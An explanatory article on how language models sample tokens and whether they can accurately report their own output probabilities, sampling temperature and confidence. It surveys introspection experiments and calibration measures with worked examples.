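# Whether language models can report their own output probabilities and sampling settings

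## How a language model chooses each token

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A second, much simpler program then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This loop produces everything a chatbot writes, including what it writes about itself. When users ask a chatbot how sure it is of an answer, how likely it was to give another one, or how random its settings make it, it gives a fluent reply. Whether that reply contains any information about the actual numbers depends on where in the loop those numbers arise and what happens to them afterwards.

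### From text to scores

A model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are mostly words and fragments of words. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 100,000, though some models have much larger ones. A short common word tends to be one token, but a rare name may take several, so the probability of a word is not always the probability of a single token.

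The network begins by replacing each token with a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers (4,096 in one version of Llama 3, a family of models from Meta with downloadable weights). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this as a running sum: each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result back in. That running vector is the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has the whole of a layer in one line,

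h_new = h_old + attention + feed-forward,

where h is the running vector and the other two terms are the outputs of the layer's two components. The attention component compares the current vector with those at earlier positions, works out a weight for each, and adds in a weighted mixture of their contents. The feed-forward component transforms the current vector without reference to any other position. Attention is therefore the only channel between positions, and it runs one way: later positions can draw on earlier ones, never the reverse.

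After the last layer, the network rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix with one column per vocabulary item. This produces a raw score, called a logit, for each token. The probabilities for the next token are therefore a fixed function of a single vector, and they are computed only after all the layers have run.

### From scores to a token

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. Whoever runs the model can first divide every logit by a number T, the sampling temperature. With z_x for the logit of token x, and the sum running over every token y in the vocabulary,

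p(x) = exp(z_x / T) / Σ_y exp(z_y / T).

At T = 1, the formula leaves the trained model's probabilities unchanged, and "next-token distribution" refers to these probabilities unless otherwise specified. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) describes what happens at other temperatures. As T approaches 0, nearly all the probability goes to the top token. At exactly 0, software always picks that token, which is called greedy decoding. As T rises above 1, the probabilities become more even. Changing T doesn't change the ranking of the tokens.

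Suppose the text so far is "For lunch she had", and the vocabulary holds just three tokens: soup, rice and bread, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so soup gets 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. The same sum at three temperatures, with rounding, gives:

| Temperature | soup | rice | bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
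| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A real vocabulary has a long tail of very unlikely tokens. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that text sampled from the full distribution of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, became incoherent. They attributed this to the tail, which contains tens of thousands of poor candidates that are each improbable but together come up too often. Top-k and top-p sampling both cut off the tail. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of tokens kept varies from step to step.

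In the example, setting k = 2 removes bread and leaves soup and rice with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Setting p = 0.9 does the same at T = 1, because soup and rice together reach 0.91. If the software applies the temperature before the cut-off, they reach only 0.81 at T = 2, so bread stays in. Temperature and cut-offs make up the decoding settings.

Suppose the software draws "rice", which happens about one time in four at T = 1. It appends "rice" to the text, and the next step starts by looking up the vector for "rice" in the table used for every token. *N-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training methods, describes this lookup as a function of the token's identity. The lookup does not use the 0.67 probability of "soup" or the value of T. The network therefore receives the same new input whether T was 0.5, where "rice" had a 12% chance, or 2, where it had a 31% chance. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues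 (2025) write in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* that ordinary generation "discards the distribution".

After a token is drawn, the network normally receives only that token's vector, without the probabilities of the alternatives. Zhuang and colleagues tried to restore this information by feeding the network a blend of the drawn token's vector and the vectors of the alternatives, weighted by their probabilities. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 percentage points across four models and four benchmarks, though some of that gain may come from an extra setting that they tuned on two of the benchmarks.

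When a model computes the probabilities for its next token, attention can still read the keys and values stored for earlier positions (its stored states, or key-value cache), which come from the same computation that produced the earlier token probabilities. Temperature is not stored this way. Krishnamurthy describes generation as a process in which the stored states and the sampled token together determine the next stored states. Temperature affects which token is sampled but does not appear in the update itself. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue less formally that a model has no direct access to its temperature and that its developers do not train it to detect one. Unless someone writes the value into the prompt, any knowledge the model has of its temperature must come from the text.

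Outsiders also have less access to token probabilities and sampling settings than they used to. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.4*, requests can set temperature and top-p or return token probabilities only when the model's reasoning is turned off. Setting temperature, top-p or top-k on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Models with downloadable weights and older commercial models are therefore the practical choice for anyone who wants to vary the settings and check a model's self-report against the true values.

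### Surprise and entropy

Two summaries of a distribution come up constantly in this field. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At T = 1 soup carries a surprise of 0.41 nats, rice 1.41 and bread 2.41. Entropy is the average surprise, with each token weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ_x p(x) ln p(x) = 0.67 × 0.41 + 0.24 × 1.41 + 0.09 × 2.41 ≈ 0.83 nats.

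The entropy would be 0 if one token were certain, and 1.10 if all three were equally likely. In the example, it falls to 0.44 at T = 0.5 and rises to 1.02 at T = 2. Entropy describes the distribution before a token is chosen, whereas surprise is calculated for a token that has already appeared.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out that surprise and entropy should agree on average over a model's own text, as long as the tokens are drawn from the same distribution used to compute surprise. If surprise is computed at T = 1 but tokens are drawn at T = 2, the average surprise in the example is 1.09 nats, compared with an entropy of 0.83. If they are drawn at T = 0.5, it falls to 0.56. The mismatch is therefore evidence of the temperature for any process that can compute both surprise and entropy.

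### Base models, post-trained models and whose text it is

Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, they adjust the network to lower the average surprise of the actual next token (the negative log of the probability the model gave it) across trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model, which continues any text it is given. They then train it further on example conversations, human preferences between answers, or tasks that a program can mark, which produces a post-trained model, the familiar assistant. Pretraining pushes the model's probabilities towards real frequencies, because when similar texts continue in different ways, average surprise is lowest if the model spreads its probability in the same proportions. A reward for good answers does not tie the probabilities to real frequencies in this way.

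Post-trained models can have very narrow distributions, at least on their own replies. G. and Lindsey measured a median entropy of 0.02 nats for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on its own chat output, against 1.74 nats on web text. The two texts differ in both author and format, so the comparison doesn't show which matters more. In a choice between two tokens, 0.02 nats corresponds to probabilities of roughly 99.7% and 0.3%. Even at T = 2, the likelier token would be chosen about 95% of the time. Temperature therefore makes little difference to the output at many positions in an assistant's reply.

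Grover's results on arithmetic problems fit this. The accuracy of Mixtral-8x7B, a post-trained model, went from 30.4% under greedy decoding to 30.3% at T = 1, and a second post-trained model's accuracy changed about as little. The accuracy of the only base model tested, OLMoE-7B, fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. This is weak evidence about base models in general, because OLMoE-7B did poorly even under greedy decoding and almost never followed the instruction to output only a number.

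It also matters who wrote the text a model is processing. Text the model generated is called on-policy text. A prefill is text that someone else places in the model's turn, which the model then continues. G. and Lindsey, for instance, asked a model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, then started its reply with "Haggis is". The network receives these tokens in the same form and place as its own, with no label showing who wrote them. If a model can tell that it did not write them, it must do so from how well they match what it would otherwise have produced.

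### The probability of a sentence and the probability that it is true

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If each of twenty tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole string has a probability of about 0.12. A correct sentence can therefore have a low probability just because there are many other ways to word it. How to count those wordings together is a separate problem.

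A high probability does not mean that a statement is true. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rises each time the text repeats it. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones. It would be odd to read this rise as growing confidence in what the phrase asserts. Krishnamurthy defines hallucination as a model giving high probability to a false claim, and his definition relies on a separate check, such as a database or a human fact-checker, to establish whether the claim is true.

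A language model may assign "cheese" a fairly high probability after the words "The moon is made of", because people often write that phrase, yet assign "yes" a very low probability when a user asks whether the moon is made of cheese. Both are next-token probabilities, but only the second has much to do with the claim, and even that is strictly the probability of the word "yes" rather than of the claim being true.

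Even a short reply involves many numbers: the probabilities of the possible next tokens at each step, the entropy of those probabilities, the surprisal of each token already in the text, the decoding settings, the probability of the whole answer, and perhaps something that works as an estimate of whether the answer is right. Some of these exist inside the network while it runs, but the decoding settings never enter it. The question is which of these numbers a model can report, and how.

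## What later steps can recover of an earlier distribution

Once the software has drawn "rice" after "For lunch she had", the 0.67 probability of "soup" appears nowhere in the text. But later steps have access to the stored states at earlier positions as well as the drawn token, and the same network can compute the same distribution again from the earlier words. What a model later writes about its probabilities is therefore not necessarily invented.

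### How much the drawn token carries

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most log2(128,000) bits of information, or about 17. Nobody could recover the full distribution of 128,000 probabilities from that token alone. For example, "soup" would be the most likely outcome whether its probability was 0.67 or 0.95. So Zhuang and colleagues are right that ordinary generation discards the distribution, if their claim is only about the new input, which is the sampled token.

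The distribution is more compact than its length suggests, however, because the final vector at that position determines all of it. In Qwen3-1.7B, one of the small models in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), that vector has 2,048 numbers, while the vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens. At 16 bits per number, the vector can hold about 33,000 bits, nearly two thousand times as many as the token. A later step with access to this vector, or to something close to it, would hardly need the token to recover the distribution.

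Later steps have, in one sense, all the information needed to recover an earlier distribution, because the distribution at any position is a fixed function of the network's weights and the tokens up to that position. The 17-bit limit matters for an outsider who sees the token but doesn't have the model. The obstacle for the model itself is computation, since it may not be able to work out the old probabilities and put them into words in the layers it has left.

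### Which layers attention can reach

Within each layer, attention uses three vectors per position. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains informally that the query represents the information needed at a position, the key represents the information available there, and the value represents the content passed on from it. Software stores the keys and values of past positions only to avoid recomputing them. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) notes that they contain no information beyond what is in the running vector, since they are projections of that vector at each layer.

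Each of the 28 layers in Qwen3-1.7B computes its keys and values from the vector that enters it. When layer 10 attends to an earlier position, it therefore reads from a vector that nine layers have processed, and layer 28 reads from one that 27 layers have processed. No layer follows layer 28, so its output is never turned into keys and values, and later positions cannot attend to it. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) likewise notes that the cache is passed to the next step, while the last layer's output is used only to compute the current next-token probabilities.

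A second limit of this arrangement is that only the rest of layer L and the layers above it can process what a later position fetches through attention in layer L. If the model fetches a nearly finished distribution in layer 27, it has almost no layers left to pick out one token's probability, convert it to a percentage and choose the word for it. Information near the top can get back to the lower layers only if the model writes it out as a token.

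Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) showed in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* how much this can reduce accuracy. They built a variant in which every layer can read a blend of all the layers at earlier positions, and trained it alongside a standard transformer on tasks that require constant updating. When tracking a position on a small grid through 100 moves, the standard model reached 68% accuracy and the variant reached 100%. On short programs with three variables, the scores were 33.7% and 99.1%. In the standard model, each change to a variable pushed its current value one layer higher until no layers remained. Doubling the depth from four layers to eight raised its accuracy on the programs only to 47.4%. These were small models on toy problems, so the results show that the limit is real, but not how soon a model with 60 or 80 layers would reach it.

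Later steps cannot attend to the last layer's output at an earlier position, but this may limit them less than having few layers left to process what they can read. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) used the logit lens, which applies the final matrix to the running vector at each layer as if the network had already finished. In Llama 3.1 70B, the resulting predictions moved steadily towards the final distribution from about the middle of the network onwards. Attention should therefore be able to read a fairly close approximation of that distribution.

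In ordinary tasks, later positions seem to make little use of what the upper layers compute at earlier positions. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the upper half at earlier positions only, using ten school mathematics problems, the computation at later positions barely changed, except in a few layers at the very top. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, replaced the vectors at all earlier positions with random ones. Three models still named capital cities as accurately as before if the replacement came in roughly the top 30% of layers. For simple sums, a fourth model tolerated it only in the top 10%, and on a reading-comprehension test Mistral-7B scored below normal however late the replacement came. None of these tasks requires knowledge of an earlier distribution, so the results are better evidence of what ordinary tasks need than of what attention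 could retrieve if a question required it.

### Reading, recomputing and inferring

Suppose that a few lines after "For lunch she had rice", a user asks how likely "soup" had been. The model could arrive at the correct answer, about 67%, in three ways.

The network could estimate the probability from its stored states. It computed the distribution at the position of "had", so attention would have to retrieve an intermediate version of the prediction from a late layer at that position, and the remaining layers would have to convert it into a number. The estimate could be close to the actual probability and reflect quirks of the original computation that the words do not reveal. This fails if the intermediate prediction is too rough, if too few layers remain, or if the network never learned to turn such a vector into a percentage, which pretraining does little to teach.

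Recomputing the distribution means working out again, at a later position, what the model would put after "For lunch she had". Those words are still in the context, but so are "rice" and the user's question, and the presence of "rice" may change the probability the model gives "soup". The original computation also used every layer, whereas a recomputation for a report has to finish early enough to leave some layers for producing the report. The model can avoid this constraint by writing the sentence out again, which makes every layer available for the recomputation. However, the new distribution is then also produced at the top of the network, and only a token sampled from it is passed on.

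The model could also infer the answer from the visible text, as any reader could. Soup is a common lunch, so 60% or 70% is a decent guess. This works well when the model's probabilities follow ordinary usage, but post-training often makes them depart from it, and inference then does badly. For example, the model may give nearly all its probability to one of several wordings that a reader would find equally natural.

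Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, draws the contrast between reading and recomputing for a related task, in which a model judges whether it meant to produce a certain word. He describes the two as ends of a spectrum, because attention can draw on any layer, from an early one that represents only the word to a late one that represents a prediction. He does not count inference from the model's own earlier output as introspection.

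### Why a conversation cannot separate them

Because attention runs one way, the states at a position depend only on the tokens up to that point. If someone deletes the cache and feeds the same tokens back in, the network rebuilds the same states. A user therefore can't find out by asking questions whether a model kept its earlier states or recomputed them from the text. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* when they pasted answers that a model had generated earlier into a new prompt and treated the resulting states as those of the original generation.

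Rounding errors are a small exception. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, notes that low-precision arithmetic can give different results depending on which other texts the hardware processes in the same batch. He trained models to report which of their internal sub-networks had handled a given token. When two sub-networks were nearly tied and the choice changed between batched and single processing, the models named one of the two but could only guess which one had been used.

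An experimenter has to interfere with the network to separate the routes. The direct test for reading is to alter the stored states and leave the text unchanged. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model. While the model processed a fixed first exchange, they added a vector for a concept, such as death or music, to its middle layers. They removed the vector before asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The text was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answers had to come from the stored states.

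The injection barely changed the probability of "yes" when the prompt contained only the question, raising it from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document on how attention carries earlier states forward, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. Part of that increase could be general disturbance, since the injection also shifted answers to questions the model tends to get wrong anyway, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. But disturbance cannot explain why the upper layers also carried information about which of nine concepts had been injected, up to 1.66 bits out of a possible 3.17. Stored states can evidently affect a report, but this experiment doesn't show whether a model could report the difference between a probability of 0.67 and one of 0.60, which is a much subtler signal than an injected concept.

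A "yes" also doesn't prove that a model detected an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt alone pushed a model towards a concept, with no direct change to its internal states. Four open-weight models often classed these trials as injections, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish the two. They may have detected that something was unusual without detecting its cause.

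Blocking attention can test whether a model recomputes its answer when the question arrives. If it does, it needs the original words, and cutting the reporting position off from them should ruin the report. An answer already stored at some other position should survive. Kumaran and colleagues used such cuts to argue that a model's confidence in an answer is largely in place just after the answer ends. But a cut can mislead. In their experiment, blocking the path to the stored confidence changed almost nothing when the prompt was long, probably because the information could travel indirectly through the more than one hundred tokens in between. The effect appeared once they shortened the prompt. For an earlier token distribution, one could cut access to the position of "had" in the upper layers only, which would remove the late-layer draft of the distribution but leave the word itself readable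 in the lower layers.

Testing for inference requires a different comparison, which is to give the same text to another model or a simple classifier and see whether it does as well. Singh and colleagues applied this test to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had labelled sentences according to a model's internal states and found that the model could learn to predict the labels from examples. Classifiers given only the initial token vectors, before any layer had run, matched or beat the model's predictions. A correct report of an internal quantity therefore doesn't prove privileged access, because the quantity may be predictable from the text alone.

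### Temperature leaves a trace only in the words

Because temperature never enters the network, reading and recomputing can at best return the probabilities at T = 1. But temperature does affect which tokens appear. In the lunch example, seeing "rice" multiplies the odds in favour of T = 2 over T = 0.5 by about 2.6, and seeing "soup" divides them by about 1.7. A single word is weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates over a passage. To weigh it, the model needs some idea of the T = 1 probabilities, which it would have to get by one of the three routes above.

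### Information that is present but unused

All this concerns what the network contains, but a model may contain a quantity without using it or being able to put it into words, and there is good evidence for this. Kumaran and colleagues used simple linear readouts to recover a model's stated confidence from its internal states, even at positions where changing the state had no effect on what the model reported. G. and Lindsey could also read entropy off internal states, but pushing the states towards higher or lower entropy barely changed the output, whereas pushing them towards higher or lower surprise did change it.

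Giving a model more information does not guarantee that it can use it. When Zhuang and colleagues fed QwQ-32B the whole distribution without singling out the drawn token, its average score on four benchmarks fell from 72.9% to 61.0%. They also tried feeding output vectors back in directly, but models could not use them without retraining.

The remedy is to intervene as well as decode. If changing a stored quantity while keeping the text fixed changes the report in the matching direction, the report depends on that quantity. Singh and colleagues consider this insufficient evidence of strong introspection, because a simple rule that prints a warning whenever some internal number crosses a threshold would pass the same test. A reliable rule of that kind would still be enough for the narrower question of whether a stated probability is informative about the real one.

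A failure to report is harder to interpret. In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the signal of an injection was strong a few layers below the top but faded before the output, so a model could answer "no" while its upper layers pointed to "yes". Models may also fail because they haven't been trained to report. Geiping found that training could teach models to report several quantities from earlier positions, including entropy, although his criteria don't establish whether the trained models read these values or recompute them.

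## Which probabilities a self-report can be scored against

Scoring a model's report of its own probability requires choosing which probability the report should match, and different studies have chosen differently. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and its only possible replies are "Canberra", with probability 0.40, "The capital is Canberra", with 0.35, and "Sydney", with 0.25. It replies "Canberra", and the user asks how likely it was to say that. The model could truthfully answer 40%, the probability of that exact reply, or 75%, the probability of naming Canberra in either wording. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 would change these figures to 46% and 82%.

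### What "how likely" can refer to

The narrowest target is the next-token distribution, which applies to one position in the text. In the example, if each word is a single token, the distribution at the start of the reply is 0.40 for "Canberra", 0.35 for "The" and 0.25 for "Sydney". After "The capital is", the probability of "Canberra" is 1, because the example allows no other continuation.

Decoding settings change how often each reply appears. Setting T = 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results. The squares are 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625, which sum to 0.345, so the new probabilities are 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18, and Canberra has 0.82 in all. A top-p cut-off of 0.7 would remove "Sydney" and make Canberra certain. This arithmetic treats each reply as a single choice. In longer replies the software applies the temperature at every token, which generally gives a different result from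 squaring the probabilities of whole strings. Two programs running the same weights can also produce meaningfully different distributions, as *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes.

A user who asks about Canberra probably doesn't care how the model phrased it. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that wordings such as "computer" and "PC" compete for probability, so the likeliest string need not express the best answer. The probability of an answer is the sum over all the replies that express it:

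P(answer a) = Σ P(y), over every reply y that expresses a.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) estimated this by sampling 50 replies per question and grouping them by meaning. Outside mathematics, a second language model did the grouping. The total therefore depends on the rule for what counts as the same answer, and it isn't obvious whether "Canberra" and "Canberra, in New South Wales" should count as one.

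Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The answer's overall probability is then an average over the chains r that the model might have written:

P(a) = Σ_r P(r) P(a | r).

Suppose 90% of reasoning chains conclude that the capital is Canberra and 10% that it is Sydney, and the model then gives the matching answer with probability 0.99. The average probability for Canberra is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.89. But when the model answers, the probability is 0.99 for whichever city the reasoning favoured, even if that is Sydney. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) found this pattern in models that answer questions about images. In one example, the probability of "3 inches" rose sharply as the reasoning converged on it, although the correct answer was 2. After the reasoning, an answer's probability mostly measures agreement with what the model has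 already written. In one task in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a model predicts the probabilities it will state after reasoning through an ethical dilemma, so the prediction is scored against another report rather than a frequency.

The probabilities can also depend on how the question is worded. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a clinical illustration in which a model assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation" under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under an equivalent prompt. The favoured phrase changes, but the total for urgent care stays at 0.60. In practice, the totals can change too. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing changed the shares of GPT-4.1's answers in three grading categories by less than 3 percentage points, and those of the far smaller Qwen-3 0.6B by up to 8.7.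 These shares are calculated over several hundred questions, so larger shifts on single questions can cancel out. Because wording can matter, *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) defines a model's answer distribution only for a fixed prompt and fixed decoding settings. The alternative is to average over wordings, which requires choosing which ones to include.

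Finally, the user may want to know how likely the answer is to be right. A single answer is either right or wrong, so a figure such as 75% can be checked only over a set of answers. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) bases its account of probability on this kind of check, and counts predictions as calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur. Grouping wordings together does not give the probability that the answer is right. In Dixon's illustration, the model gives urgent wordings a combined probability of 0.60, but a correction fitted on other cases might put the probability that the patient's condition is urgent at 0.51.

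The table compares a report of 75% with each target. It assumes, in addition, that a reworded question would give Canberra 0.65.

| Target | True value | A report of 75% is |
|---|---|---|
| First token, or exact reply, "Canberra" at T = 1 | 0.40 | far too high |
| Exact reply "Canberra" at T = 0.5 | 0.46 | far too high |
| Canberra in any wording at T = 1 | 0.75 | right |
| Canberra in any wording at T = 0.5 | 0.82 | too low |
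| Canberra, averaged over chains of reasoning | 0.89 | too low |
| Canberra, averaged over two phrasings of the question | 0.70 | slightly too high |
| Canberra is in fact the capital | 1 | too low |

### Measuring how far off a report is

Total variation distance compares two whole distributions. *Sample What You Say* (2026) defines it as half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_x |p(x) − q(x)|.

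If the model reports 90% for Canberra and 10% for Sydney, the report's distance is ½ (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15 from the true probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and 0.08 from the T = 0.5 probabilities.

Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average extra surprise for someone who relied on the reported probabilities q when the true ones were p:

KL(p, q) = Σ_x p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x)) = 0.75 ln(0.75 / 0.90) + 0.25 ln(0.25 / 0.10) ≈ 0.09 nats.

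If the model had reported 100% for Canberra, the divergence would be infinite, because the report would give no probability to Sydney, which the model sometimes answers. Total variation would be 0.25. Price and colleagues recommend total variation partly because it remains usable in such cases. Both measures require the true distribution, which often has to be estimated by repeated sampling. With 20 samples, an estimate of a true probability of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.10, so a perfect report can easily appear wrong by ten percentage points.

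The Brier score needs only a yes-or-no outcome. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. If the model names Canberra 75% of the time, a report of 75% has an expected score of 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875, and a report of 90% has 0.21. The true probability always gives the lowest expected score, which is why some training methods use the Brier score as a reward. The outcome can be whether the model named Canberra when asked again or whether the answer was right, so choosing the Brier score does not determine which probability the report is scored against.

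Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. Say a model states 90% confidence for ten answers and gets seven right, then states 60% for ten more and gets six right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10.

AUROC, a measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The 13 right and 7 wrong answers in this example form 91 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 28 of them and ties in 45, so the AUROC is (28 + 22.5) / 91, or 0.55, barely above the 0.5 of random ranking. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) puts typical values for confidence signals on factual questions at 0.70 to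 0.85. Even with an AUROC of 0.71, a model in the paper's simulation that was wrong 25% of the time had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5%.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether stated confidence rises and falls with the model's answer probability, whether the two numbers are close, and whether stated confidence matches accuracy. Stated confidence correlated slightly more with the model's own probabilities in post-trained models than in base models (0.17 against 0.12, a difference that could be chance), but the post-trained models' calibration error was clearly worse (0.29 against 0.19).

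### How asking changes the distribution

A request for a report becomes part of the text from which the model computes its probabilities. When a user asks for an answer and a confidence together, the request can change the answer. When the user asks for the confidence afterwards, the model may describe what it would say now, because the text added since it began answering can also change its estimates.

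*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured how much the probability of a fixed answer depends on the prompt. Five post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions under a prompt that asked for a best guess and its probability. Kim and Kang then computed the probability of the same answers after other prompts. The geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities averaged 0.73 under the original prompt and 0.15 after the question alone. Chat models probably tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, such as "The capital is Canberra", which would leave little probability for "Canberra" on its own.

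The prompt also changed which answers scored higher than others, enough to affect which method of measuring confidence looks better. Most of that change came from the instruction to give only a short guess, and the request for a probability added less. So removing only the request for a probability does not make the result neutral.

A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request for it is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), equivalent prompts about the same fixed answers changed two models' confidence by 4 to 8 percentage points on average and moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that rewording the request for confidence made stated confidence vary more than rewording the request for an answer did.

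An experimenter can keep the two distributions separate by making two copies of the conversation. The first stops just before the model answers, and the experimenter reads the true probabilities there directly or estimates them by repeated sampling. The second continues to the question about likelihood, where the model gives its report. If the original prompt already asked for a confidence, the first copy must keep that request.

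### What a claim of self-knowledge has to beat

Since a report can be accurate by inference alone, it has to beat baselines that have no access to the model's states. The simplest is a constant guess. In the example with twenty answers, 13 were right, so stating 65% every time would give an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.228, both better than the model's 0.10 and 0.245. Only AUROC, at exactly 0.5, would show that the guess doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues make the same point about a model that states 60% for everything and is right 60% of the time. Constant guesses also do well when the target is the model's own distribution, because post-trained models often have very narrow distributions. If a model repeats its answer nearly every time on most questions, "almost certain" is usually correct.

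A stronger baseline than a constant guess is the base rate for each kind of question. Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn to hedge whenever a prompt mentions something obscure, without detecting anything about its own state. That rule would also beat a constant guess on AUROC. A self-report therefore has to predict differences between questions that look equally hard to an outside observer.

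Other models can also supply a base rate. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) used this comparison for self-reports about behaviour, such as sycophancy, rather than about probabilities. Models that predicted their own behaviour from a record of it scored 0.19 on average. An outside analyst with the same record scored 0.28, and using the average behaviour of other models as the prediction scored 0.53.

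The most demanding comparison is with another model given the same text, as in the test for inference described earlier. For the comparison to be fair, the second model should be about as capable as the first, do a similar amount of computation, and be unable to sample from the first.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested whether a model's stated preference between two words or sentences matched its own probabilities better than it matched those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. They used this comparison because similar models agree with each other anyway, and every model is most similar to itself. Across 21 models, stated preferences matched the model's own probabilities no better than similarity predicted.

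### The model's own distribution or the truth

Yona and colleagues argue for scoring expressed uncertainty against the model's own distribution, so that "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer again. They consider this achievable in principle because the model contains all the information needed, whereas no model can always tell which of its beliefs are false. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) adds that scoring against correctness ties reports to error rates over a whole dataset, so a model can look calibrated while misreporting its uncertainty about a particular answer. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, apply the same standard to sentences that summarize all the answers a model might give.

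A self-report can match a model's output probability and still mislead the user, because a model can be consistently wrong. If a model always answered "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, it would be correct to report a 100% probability for that answer. This kind of error is common enough to matter. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* examined nine errors by a DeepSeek model and eight by Claude Sonnet, drawing three further samples for each. All three samples supported the wrong answer in four of the DeepSeek errors and two of the Claude Sonnet errors.

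*Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that such overconfidence is expected. A model trained to give good answers should concentrate its probability on its best guess, just as a contestant who is 60% sure of an answer would still give it every time. On this view, good training itself produces the gap between answer probability and accuracy.

"The model's own confidence" may also not be a single number. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) estimated it in three ways for the same chains of reasoning. For QwQ-32B on a set of very hard questions, the averages were 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70. When the paper compared confidence with how decisively the models wrote, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked more faithful than QwQ-32B on two of the estimates and slightly less faithful on the third, which was based on resampling. The estimates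 disagree partly because they are defined differently. One rescales an average of log-probabilities to fit between 0 and 1, and there is no reason to expect the result to equal the probability of repeating a step. An exactly specified target, such as the probability of naming Canberra at T = 1 after a given prompt, avoids this problem.

Scoring a self-report against the truth requires no access to the model's probabilities and measures what most users want to know. But a model can score well by judging how hard a question is, which an outsider could also do.

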